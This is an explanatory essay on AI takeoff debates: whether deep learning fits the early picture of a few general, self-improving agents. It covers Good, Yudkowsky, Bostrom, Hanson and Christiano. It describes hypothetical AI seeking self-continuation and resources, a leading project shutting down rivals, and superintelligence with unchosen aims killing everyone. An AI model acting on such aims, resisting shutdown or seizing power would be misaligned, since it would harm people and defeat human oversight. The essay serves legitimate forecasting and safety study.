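# Does scaled deep learning fit the early picture of a few general, self-improving AI agents?

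## The early picture and the way AI is built now

From the 1960s to the mid-2010s, most people who wrote about the dangers of very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expected a small number of systems that could reason about any subject, pursue goals, improve their own design and quickly surpass human ability. AI has since advanced instead through large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A few companies train these networks on enormous collections of text and other data, then run many copies of each. Researchers disagree on whether this supports the older expectation, refutes it or has yet to test it.

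### The early picture

The expectation goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, reprints the passage in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*.

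Good (1962) had sketched the idea a few years earlier. He imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and then a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, and science would develop explosively from there. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" rather than hand-written rules. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use, since machines would design them.

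Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at MIRI, gave the idea a more definite mechanism. He coined the term "seed AI". *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, defines it as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Such an AI might begin with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level only after many rounds of rewriting. Recursive self-improvement is the broader term for a loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement.

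*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this prospect, mostly in late 2008. Yudkowsky used "foom" for a fast, local increase in an AI's capability. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting system would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly deliver technology that would take people decades. "Local" means that the increase happens inside one system or project while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

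The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these ideas their fullest treatment in 2014. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, asked whether people could build a seed AI and set its initial conditions so as to make an intelligence explosion survivable. A superintelligence, in the working definition that Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, put to him in an interview, greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom's name for the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it is the takeoff, and he described its speed with a simple ratio:

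rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter on this subject, lists the three takeoff speeds that Bostrom distinguished: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

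People have therefore never agreed on how long "fast" is. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the same dispute, gives Yudkowsky's expected range as a few hours to a few years, depending on when the measurement starts. A rise over three years would be fast by that range but would clearly fall outside the 2008 wording.

### Five claims

The early picture combines five separate claims about advanced AI. The table lists each claim with an invented case in which it is true and the other four are false.

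| Claim | What it asserts | A case in which only this claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| General | One system can do nearly any intellectual task that a person can do. | Dozens of firms sell equally good question-answering programs, which human engineers took decades to perfect and which never act unprompted. |
| Agentic | Advanced AI pursues objectives over many steps and chooses actions by their expected results. | Thousands of warehouses run planning robots that human engineers improve a little each year and that are useless elsewhere. |
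| Self-improving | AI does the work of making better AI, and each new version is better at that work. | Many vendors sell chip-design software that helps to design the chips for its own successor, with modest gains each time. |
| Sudden | AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. | Human scientists publish a method that lifts every laboratory's protein-modelling software far past the experts within a month. |
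| Few in number | One system, or a handful, holds nearly all of the most advanced capability. | Only two governments can afford the best weather-forecasting program, a passive tool that their engineers refine year by year. |

The early writers knew that some of these claims could be true without the others. Yudkowsky's example of self-improvement without a sudden rise was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb, got somewhat better at modifying them and then stopped improving. He also argued, as Hanson and Yudkowsky record, that a sudden rise does not need self-improvement, because human intelligence broke sharply with what came before it even though no early human could rewrite a brain. MIRI allowed that after the first superintelligence, other laboratories might be anywhere from weeks to decades away from building a second, a third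 and a fourth. A delay of weeks would produce a very different world from a delay of decades, and the power of the first machine does not determine how long the delay would be.

Generality is also a matter of degree. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how AI systems' breadth, independence and the length of task they can handle might all grow smoothly. Eventually a system would be able to do everything a person can. By then, he suggested, it might already outperform people at most tasks, and it would share the world with many other highly capable systems, some broad and some narrow. In that case, the early picture would be right about generality but wrong about a sudden rise and a small number of agents.

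Evidence for one claim therefore supports another only if the two are linked. Early writers proposed such links, mainly that self-improvement would make the rise sudden and leave one project far ahead, but each link needs its own argument.

### From specialised systems to general-purpose models

For most of the period in which these ideas took shape, engineers designed or trained each working AI system for one task or a narrow family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its builders wrote rules for scoring a chess position and made special chips that examined around 200 million positions a second, looking ahead through possible moves and replies. It could not have played draughts without a new program. Yudkowsky contrasted Deep Blue's search through the raw tree of moves with Kasparov's search through the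 game's compressed regularities.

Learning from experience did not by itself remove this limit. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), by Mnih and colleagues at the company DeepMind, describes a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score. On more than half of them it reached at least three quarters of a professional human tester's score. The network design and learning method were the same for every game, but the researchers trained a new network for each one, and a network trained on one game had no skill at another.

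A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is one large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

The network is nearly always some form of transformer, a design that Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it, in proportions computed anew for each passage, so "bank" can have one meaning after "river" and another after "savings". After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that govern these calculations. Earlier language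 networks mostly read words one at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once. This suits graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, and it sets the parameters. The model receives a passage and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program compares these with the actual next token. The penalty for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right token. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and it repeats this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. Predicting the next line of a proof, a recipe or a piece of software well depends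 on regularities in mathematics, cooking and code, so the model picks up many skills by learning to predict, without anyone listing the tasks to be learned.

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that the model GPT-3, after pretraining alone, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when its input contained a few worked examples, with no change to its parameters. On many tests it still did worse than systems trained specifically for that task.

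A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, since lists of questions are common in its data. To make the model helpful, developers continue training it on a far smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers written by people. This step, called fine-tuning, adjusts the model's parameters much as pretraining does.

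In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, each attempt is scored, and the training program makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), based the scores on human preferences. People ranked the model's answers, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the scores. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Since about 2024, developers have also relied heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests. Models trained on such tasks write out many steps of working before they answer.

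The last step takes place outside the network. A model only outputs tokens, so to let it act, developers place it inside a program that looks for commands in its output, such as commands to search the web or run code. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is done or someone stops it. Because the model's parameters are a file of numbers, a company can load them onto many machines and run thousands of these loops at once, each on a different job. A few models can therefore have a very large number of running copies.

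### Why computing power became the main input

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation for pretraining a transformer is six operations per parameter per token, with two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

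Developers came to spend so heavily on this input for two reasons. First, prediction error falls in a regular pattern, known as a scaling law, as compute, data and model size grow together, so a company can estimate in advance how much a bigger training run will reduce it. Second, one run serves every later use of the model. Improvements to Deep Blue made it better at chess, whereas a better pretrained model tends to be better at translation, programming and legal drafting at once, and the revenue from all of them can pay for the next run.

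Sevilla and colleagues found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that it grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024. At the lower rate, training compute grows about a million-fold in ten years. Better chips account for only part of this growth. The rest came from using more chips and running them for longer, at rising cost.

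Progress also depends on better methods. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), also written with Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues estimated that these halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, though with a wide margin of error. Still, the scale of spending seems odd given some early expectations. In the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky suspected that a mind roughly comparable to a human one could fit on a desktop computer of the day, perhaps even one from 1996. He called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. He was also estimating the computer that a well-designed mind would need, not the cost of finding the design by training.

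People hold four views on what this history means for the early picture. Its defenders think scaled training is another way to reach a few general agents that improve themselves and leave everyone else behind. Gradualists expect AI to transform the world through steady growth across many systems and firms, with no single project pulling far ahead. Proponents of AI services, following the engineer Eric Drexler, expect very capable AI to consist of many bounded services that people combine, with no need for one all-purpose agent. Others think today's models are not the kind of system the early writers had in mind, so the models' behaviour so far is little evidence for or against the picture.

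## The case for a few general, self-improving agents

Defenders of the early picture argue that intellectual ability has a common core, so a system good enough at one hard field will be good at most others. Designing AI is one of those fields, so the system can improve itself. Minds of different design cannot easily share what they learn, so most of the gain stays inside the project that produced it. Defenders therefore expect one general system, or very few, to end up far ahead of everything else. They expect such a system to be an agent because almost any objective would give it a reason to keep running and acquire resources.

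*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the most detailed version of the argument. In the typical case Yudkowsky imagined, an AI built at a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government begins a series of self-improvements that does not level off. He was unsure how long it would then take to reach superintelligence, and allowed for anything from seconds to years. He treated the rates of return on self-improvement as an open problem and worked through several objections.

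### A common core of ability

The evidence for a common core comes mostly from humans. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, not for nuclear physics. Yet the same kind of brain can design a nuclear power plant, which takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and heat engineering. If each field needed its own mental machinery, evolution would have had to build each piece separately, with no selection pressure to do so. Defenders of a common core infer that a few mechanisms account for most of the ability in every field. They would be very surprised by an AI method that could produce a human-level astrophysicist but not a human-level biochemist.

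Yudkowsky uses the word "general" carefully, saying that people have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees. He thinks there is plenty of room above the human level, since some people never manage to understand linear algebra. The human example shows that at least one broadly capable design exists, but not that engineers will find such a design before they have covered most of the useful fields in other ways.

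The comparison with chimpanzees also suggests that general intelligence could emerge quickly. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only about seven million years ago. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sets out the argument that a steady increase in one input produced a sudden change in what the animal could do. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but the first gave a somewhat cleverer animal and the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Alexander also converted the dates into AI terms, though he called the comparison very unlikely and forced. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to AI research since the mid-1950s, seven million years correspond to about one year.

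Yudkowsky drew a further inference from the size of the brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better neural wiring had merely let our ancestors do the same thinking with less energy, selection should have shrunk the brain. Instead, the human brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concluded that better wiring must have made extra neurons more worthwhile, and he saw no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the one before. He admitted that the data come from a single species and provide little quantitative information. He also noted that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests that selection for sheer size had weakened by then.

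Hanson objected that humans crossed a threshold that can be crossed only once. People pass on what they learn and chimpanzees barely do, so human knowledge accumulates across generations and large populations. A machine somewhat smarter than a person would not repeat that jump. Yudkowsky replied that humanity might be only one per cent of the way past the threshold. AI systems could transfer a complete skill from one to another, and thousands of copies of an Einstein could share their thoughts directly. He acknowledged that moving from no sharing to a little might matter far more than moving from a little to perfect sharing. However, the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing did, although people had crossed the threshold long before. He concluded that growth records can hardly confirm or refute such claims, but that nobody has given a good reason for the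 gains to stop at the human level.

### What evolution was selecting for

In the best-known reply to the chimpanzee comparison, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution had not been selecting for what humans later became good at. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things may therefore have gone unused for a very long time, then come quickly once selection began to favour them. AI developers want usefulness all along, so they will adopt each such change as it becomes available, and usefulness should rise fairly steadily. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but few companies would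 neglect sales for that long.

Yudkowsky answered *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in an online chat, which he and Christiano later published. He agreed that because developers aim for breadth, generality should grow at least somewhat differently in AI than it did in animals. He described GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games, as broad but shallow, because each beat chimpanzees at a wide variety of tasks but lacked a chimpanzee's depth. But he saw no reason to conclude that a system with nearly human depth in most fields and a modest effect on the world must arrive well before one with full human ability. Alexander came away thinking that the chimpanzee comparison should carry little weight.

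Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, found in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that the reply rests on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their systems. Ngo's rough guesses were a 50 per cent probability for the first and 30 per cent for the second, which gives a 15 per cent chance that both are true if they are independent.

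Ngo considered three explanations for why animals have so little culture. He gave a 45 per cent probability to Christiano's view that evolution had not selected for cultural skills directly, because language is useless to a speaker without a listener and selection acts mainly on individuals. He gave 40 per cent to the possibility that culture is of little use to an animal without better memory, reasoning and social skills, and 15 per cent to the possibility that culture is too complex for such an animal to acquire.

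If culture was simply of little use to them, a sudden jump is easier to explain. Suppose each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly. A chain of learners then lasts ten steps on average before the skill is lost, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. At 95 per cent, it lasts twenty. This small improvement in copying doubles how long a skill survives, so culture could become useful suddenly even as the underlying abilities improved gradually.

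Ngo was more sceptical about the developers. A whole field can overlook a powerful idea for years, as when researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early form of them in the book *Perceptrons*. Modern developers may also miss ideas because training sets a network's parameters automatically, so they have little idea which low-level features produce a given ability. They may also be unable to specify the abilities they want and have to train on whatever is easy to measure, much as evolution selected for one thing and got another. If a missing idea turns up late, when developers have far more compute to exploit it, the jump may be larger. Ngo judged Christiano's reply "a plausible consideration, but far from fully convincing". Writing the assessment moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

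He also disagreed with Yudkowsky's account of the human case. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he argued that the basic methods by which the brain thinks probably did not change much after the split from chimpanzees, because the two brains are so similar and the time was so short. Yudkowsky had used the same similarity to argue that human intelligence is a small addition to chimpanzee intelligence, and that engineers who can build the chimpanzee level should not need long to reach the human one. Both accounts start from the same facts and allow a rapid change in what the animal can do. They differ on whether the change came from new mental machinery or from a new use of existing machinery, and a single example cannot settle that.

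### Why the gains would stay in one project

A general system that improves quickly need not leave others behind if they can copy its improvements. Yudkowsky asked why the leading economy does not keep pulling further ahead, if knowledge makes further knowledge easier to gain. His explanation was that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3 per cent, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. Humans and chimpanzees, by contrast, exchanged practically no genes after they separated, so each improvement in the human brain stayed in the human lineage and the gap widened.

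He argued that AI projects would behave like separate species if their designs were very different. It would then be easier for a project to download a large data set and have its own system learn everything from scratch than to take over what a rival's system had learned. Improvements to one system's code would be useless in another's. He added that gains would also stay local if there were few leading projects, they did not publish most of their research, and one of them found a basic improvement that nobody else had. A late burst of progress could then turn a lead of seven days into one large enough for the leader to shut down its rivals. At the opposite extreme, many projects run similar systems that trade improvements freely, and most of each system's progress comes from the world economy around it.

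AI in the 2020s meets only some of these conditions. A few companies train the leading models and keep much of their method secret, which favours local gains. But nearly all of these companies build on the transformer, so the variety of designs that Yudkowsky had in mind has not lasted. Separately trained transformers store what they have learned in different parameters, and engineers cannot simply move a skill from one to another. They can, however, train one model on another's answers, which takes far less effort than the history of chimpanzees and humans would suggest.

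### A system that works on itself

Bostrom's ratio divides the effort put into making a system smarter by the system's recalcitrance. Suppose a system's ability starts at 10 and its recalcitrance is 5. If human engineers supply 10 units of effort a year, its ability rises by 10/5 = 2 each year. If the system also works on its own design, with effort equal to its ability at the start of each year, it gains (10 + 10)/5 = 4 in the first year, (10 + 14)/5 = 4.8 in the second and (10 + 18.8)/5 = 5.76 in the third, so each year's gain is a fifth larger than the last.

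That calculation keeps recalcitrance fixed. If the easy improvements come first, recalcitrance will rise along with ability. In the last column of the table, recalcitrance is half the system's current ability, so it also starts at 5.

| Years passed | Ability with engineers alone | Engineers and system, recalcitrance fixed | Engineers and system, recalcitrance rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
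| 1 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 26 |
| 10 | 30 | 114 | 40 |

When recalcitrance rises, the yearly gain shrinks from 4 towards 2 even though the system puts in more effort every year, so self-improvement does not guarantee acceleration. Even when recalcitrance is fixed, the combined effort takes almost four years to double, which is far slower than a takeoff in days. A takeoff that fast requires either very low recalcitrance or a system that applies its gains much more often than once a year.

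Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to reinvest its gains frequently, because it could rewrite its code or rent more processors without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He pointed out that an investment returning 1.001-fold in an hour is far better than one returning 100-fold in a year, if the investor can keep reinvesting. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the hourly return compounds to more than 6,000-fold.

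He illustrated the importance of delay with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. In Fermi's reactor, *k* reached 1.0006 and output doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said that he did not mean this as an argument by analogy, and that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium. Alexander doubted that the comparison helps at all. Nothing in AI corresponds to the loss of neutrons, so any system that can reliably improve itself is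 already past the critical point in some sense, and what matters is how long each improvement takes.

Yudkowsky's other illustration was about the speed of thought. If the people who design computer chips could think a million times faster, they would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange to expect them to still need eighteen months for each new generation of chips, even though factories and experiments would not speed up to match. He thought better methods of thinking would matter more than speed, but used speed because it is easier to imagine.

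From this he predicted that a system working on itself will either stall without outside help, as every AI had done by 2013, or break through into rapid growth. Slow, steady self-improvement would occur only in a narrow range between the two. Whether that range is narrow depends on how recalcitrance changes as ability rises. The ratio does not establish this, and nobody has a unit for measuring recalcitrance or ability.

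### A threshold in place of self-improvement

Self-improvement was central to Yudkowsky's case in 2008, but a later version of the case hardly depends on it. In a 2022 MIRI post, *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger wrote that the important conclusion had always been that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly far surpass people, and that seed AI was one way this could happen. They said that their main change of mind over the previous decade was to accept that people might "fumble their way" to an AI with drastic abilities before it had done much to improve itself. Its workings might be too complex and messy for it to redesign, but it might still master nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone.

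In this version, ordinary training raises a system's ability until it acquires something like whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack. It then becomes more competent in many fields at once, whether or not it rewrites its own design. The machine learning researcher Quintin Pope summarised the reasoning in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The argument is that evolution slowly built human minds, which then gained abilities much faster than evolution could have added them, and that training will likewise produce something inside an AI that learns much faster than the training does. Pope thought that the human case does not support this forecast.

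In the discussion beneath the 2022 post, Christiano objected that AI was already helping with AI research in an unremarkable way, through models that write mediocre code and make engineers a little more productive. He expected the help to grow until AI did most of the work. By then the feedback would have been running for some time, and *k* would have passed 1 well before takeoff, with nothing dramatic happening at that moment. He also asked why an AI should be so much better at AI research than at other skilled work. Yudkowsky had once suggested that people program poorly because the brain has no region adapted to code, which would leave a machine plenty of room to do better. Christiano observed that actual code-writing models had learned to program with much the same styles and tools as people.

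Soares replied that his expectations did not rest on self-improvement. He thought there might be several thresholds: the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, the one at which a system can redesign itself, and others that nobody has foreseen. The lowest threshold would matter most. Self-redesign might come first in a small, clean system, but developers were building huge, opaque ones, so it might play no part until the period of greatest danger was over. His best guess was still that some self-modification would occur. He said that he, Yudkowsky, or both had probably conflated the thresholds in the past.

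A later reviewer on LessWrong disputed the history in the post. Soares and Bensinger had described the old emphasis on self-improvement largely as a response to people who thought AI could never far exceed human ability. The reviewer said that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had stated on its website in about 2006 that it intended to build a seed AI itself. If that is right, the threshold version substantially revises the early picture. It keeps the sudden rise but drops the mechanism that was supposed to explain it, so it depends more on the chimpanzee comparison.

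The revised version is also hard to test in advance. When Christiano asked for predictions about the next five years, Soares answered that he would rather predict the results of particular experiments once someone had described them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports the same difficulty. Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth followed by sudden death, so years of smooth progress would fit both forecasts.

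### How its defenders read deep learning

Yudkowsky had not thought that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was the most likely route to advanced AI. Soares and Bensinger recalled that in 2003 nothing in AI worked well, including deep learning. A reasonable guess at the time was that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and that they would then build a small, clean system that could take over its own improvement. Yudkowsky gave this guess considerable weight. He imagined a system whose builders understood how it worked, though not one in which people had coded every rule by hand. His defenders say he never denied that neural networks could succeed. In their account, he objected mainly that nobody could see inside one well enough to trust it with great power, and his mistake was about how soon the networks would work.

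Yudkowsky's views on computing power were mixed even before the boom. In 2013, he called it "entirely pointless" to forecast AI by extrapolating the growth of computing power, because every better algorithm changes what a given amount of hardware can do. He wrote that most progress in AI had come from software. But he admitted he knew relatively little about the returns on sheer size. He listed several possible triggers of an intelligence explosion, including someone with money applying an unprecedented amount of computing power to algorithms "which don't entirely fail to scale". He thought enough extra hardware might tip an AI over the critical point, as extra uranium bricks do in a reactor, though he had no way to estimate the chance.

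Soares and Bensinger described two surprises. Researchers gained little understanding of intelligence, and fairly brute-force methods produced a great deal of it anyway at an affordable cost. They conceded that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go, and that others, notably DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, had forecast better. In January 2015 Soares put the chance that deep learning would lead all the way to human-level general AI at between 10 and 40 per cent. He and Yudkowsky raised their estimates after AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat a leading professional player. By 2022 Soares thought it fairly likely, though still not obvious. Neither he nor Bensinger thought this weakened the argument that a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself, but they accepted that self-improvement might begin later than they had once supposed.

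In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the way companies now make AI leaves the world worse off than if they had designed it. Companies grow their models instead of crafting them, and engineers can't interpret a network's parameters or write a chosen goal into them. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same good behaviour during training. The book's comparison is again with evolution, which favoured ancestors who enjoyed energy-rich food and produced people who invent sweeteners with no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made by anything like present methods to have aims nobody chose, and to kill everyone in pursuing them, whichever company or country builds it.

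Bostrom asked how the builders of a seed AI should set its starting conditions. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the builders of a trained network have no reliable way to set them. The same opacity also makes it harder for an AI to improve itself, since a tangled network is harder to redesign than a clean program, as Soares had said in 2022. Training thus weakens the original reason to expect a sudden rise, but it also makes any system that does rise harder to control. The book's argument about training concerns what a superintelligence would want, and it gives no separate reason to expect the rise to be sudden or limited to a few systems.

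## The case for gradual growth shared among many systems

Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano and Ben Garfinkel all doubt that a single AI project will suddenly leave the rest of the world behind, but for different reasons. Hanson thinks progress comes from a huge number of contributions that spread between projects. Christiano thinks people will build weaker versions of any powerful AI first, so the world will already have changed by the time the strongest systems arrive. Garfinkel makes a narrower point. He thinks the classic arguments for a sudden rise assume a particular way of developing AI. Each position can be accepted without the others. For example, Christiano's argument would still hold if one company built every version.

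### Hanson: many small insights that spread

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, which compares AI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. In this account, people invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention gives later inventors something to build on. Gears led to steam engines, and steam engines led to railways. The world ended up very different, but industrialisation didn't happen at any single moment.

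This comparison depends on Hanson's claim that the usefulness of insights follows something like a power law, with many small insights and few large ones. In a power law, the number of insights worth at least *v* is proportional to *v*^(−α), where the exponent α sets how quickly insights become rarer as their value rises. The table shows two invented fields, one where insights a tenth as valuable are twenty times as common (α ≈ 1.3) and one where they are only five times as common (α ≈ 0.7).

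| Value of each insight | Number if α ≈ 1.3 | Combined value | Number if α ≈ 0.7 | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 5 | 500 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 25 | 250 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 125 | 125 |
| All insights | 8,421 | 15,000 | 156 | 1,875 |

The largest insight accounts for about 7 per cent of the total value when α is 1.3 and 53 per cent when α is 0.7. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if α is above 1, in which case even the team that finds the best idea depends on thousands of ideas from elsewhere. If α is well below 1, one discovery could put its owner far ahead, even though small insights would still far outnumber large ones.

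Many small insights can still end up in one organisation. In the 2021 exchange that he and Christiano later published, Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He supposed that its parts had precedents scattered around the field, but thought only DeepMind knew how to combine so many of them in one system. The result shocked specialists, even though the first AlphaFold had already surprised them. The example is a good reply to Hanson because it accepts his account of where ideas come from and still leaves one organisation well ahead. It works only if rivals cannot quickly assemble the same parts.

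In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected AI projects that shared designs to outgrow a project that worked alone. He observed that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms, as when some early cars ran on steam, and that people then settle on a few designs that work. Anyone who keeps to an unusual design loses the benefit of everyone else's tools and improvements. The spread of the transformer supports Hanson's view over Yudkowsky's on whether designs would converge.

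A common design does not guarantee a close race, though. In 2021, Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics processors, could charge what Christiano described as a tenfold markup. Christiano answered that the market had been too small to attract much competition, and he predicted that the markup would shrink as rivals caught up. He had made a similar bet the year before and lost, since his semiconductor shares rose 50 per cent while Nvidia's rose 70 per cent. Nvidia then kept its lead as spending on AI grew. So a company can stay ahead for years in a rich and crowded industry. But Nvidia sells to many competing AI developers, so its lead has not put any one of them too far ahead for the others to catch up.

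Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, computer copies of particular human brains. Alexander thought this made Hanson's position less relevant, because machine learning had advanced much faster than brain copying. Yudkowsky went further and said that GPT-3's breadth had refuted Hanson's belief in narrow, domain-specific progress. The claim that improvements are numerous and spread easily does not depend on what kind of AI comes first, so neither objection refutes it.

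Hanson expected economic growth to accelerate. Extrapolating from the earlier shifts to farming and industry, he thought a future world economy might double in months or even weeks. He expected this acceleration to involve a large part of the economy, with firms trading parts, knowledge and services, and he denied that one machine in one laboratory could produce it alone.

### Christiano: weaker versions come first

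Christiano gave a short version of his argument in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), a companion to his essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse general AI would have almost as big an impact as the full version. If both are true, the worse version arrives earlier and transforms the world before the better one exists. Christiano thought this reasoning had held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

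Christiano applied the second premise even to quite weak systems. He thought an AI at the level of a chimpanzee, but built to be useful, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

His argument is partly economic. Suppose a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because its owner would earn extraordinary profits for those six months. Investors looking for such opportunities will fund these weaker systems before the strongest one arrives.

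In the 2021 chat, Christiano described how gradual growth would work in AI research itself. Total progress is the sum of what people and AI contribute, and the AI part grows faster. Suppose people contribute 100 units a year and AI contributes 1 unit, which doubles every year. After seven years AI contributes 128 units, more than people do. Total output grows by 1 per cent in the first year, 14 per cent in the fifth and 39 per cent in the seventh, so research speeds up dramatically even though each year resembles the one before it.

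Christiano estimated that AI's abilities would be doubling about once a year, rather than every few weeks, when it overtook human researchers. He asked why AI would overtake them only once its abilities were doubling every ten seconds, since it should already have done so when it was improving about as fast as they were. Similarly, if some system could go from ordinary ability to world-ending power in a day, an earlier one could probably have done so in a month and would have got there first.

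AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* lists the available arguments for a sudden rise and finds none of them very compelling so far. It also suggests that something is missing from the list, because many people who have thought about the question give a local takeoff a substantial probability.

### Yudkowsky's replies to Christiano

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a technology can be nearly complete and still have almost no effect. An hour before Fermi's reactor became critical, it was nearly critical but produced little power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80 per cent slower. A year before Bitcoin, nobody launched a currency that used 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions. Yudkowsky thought Christiano kept assuming that having most of a technology would bring at least a fair share of its impact.

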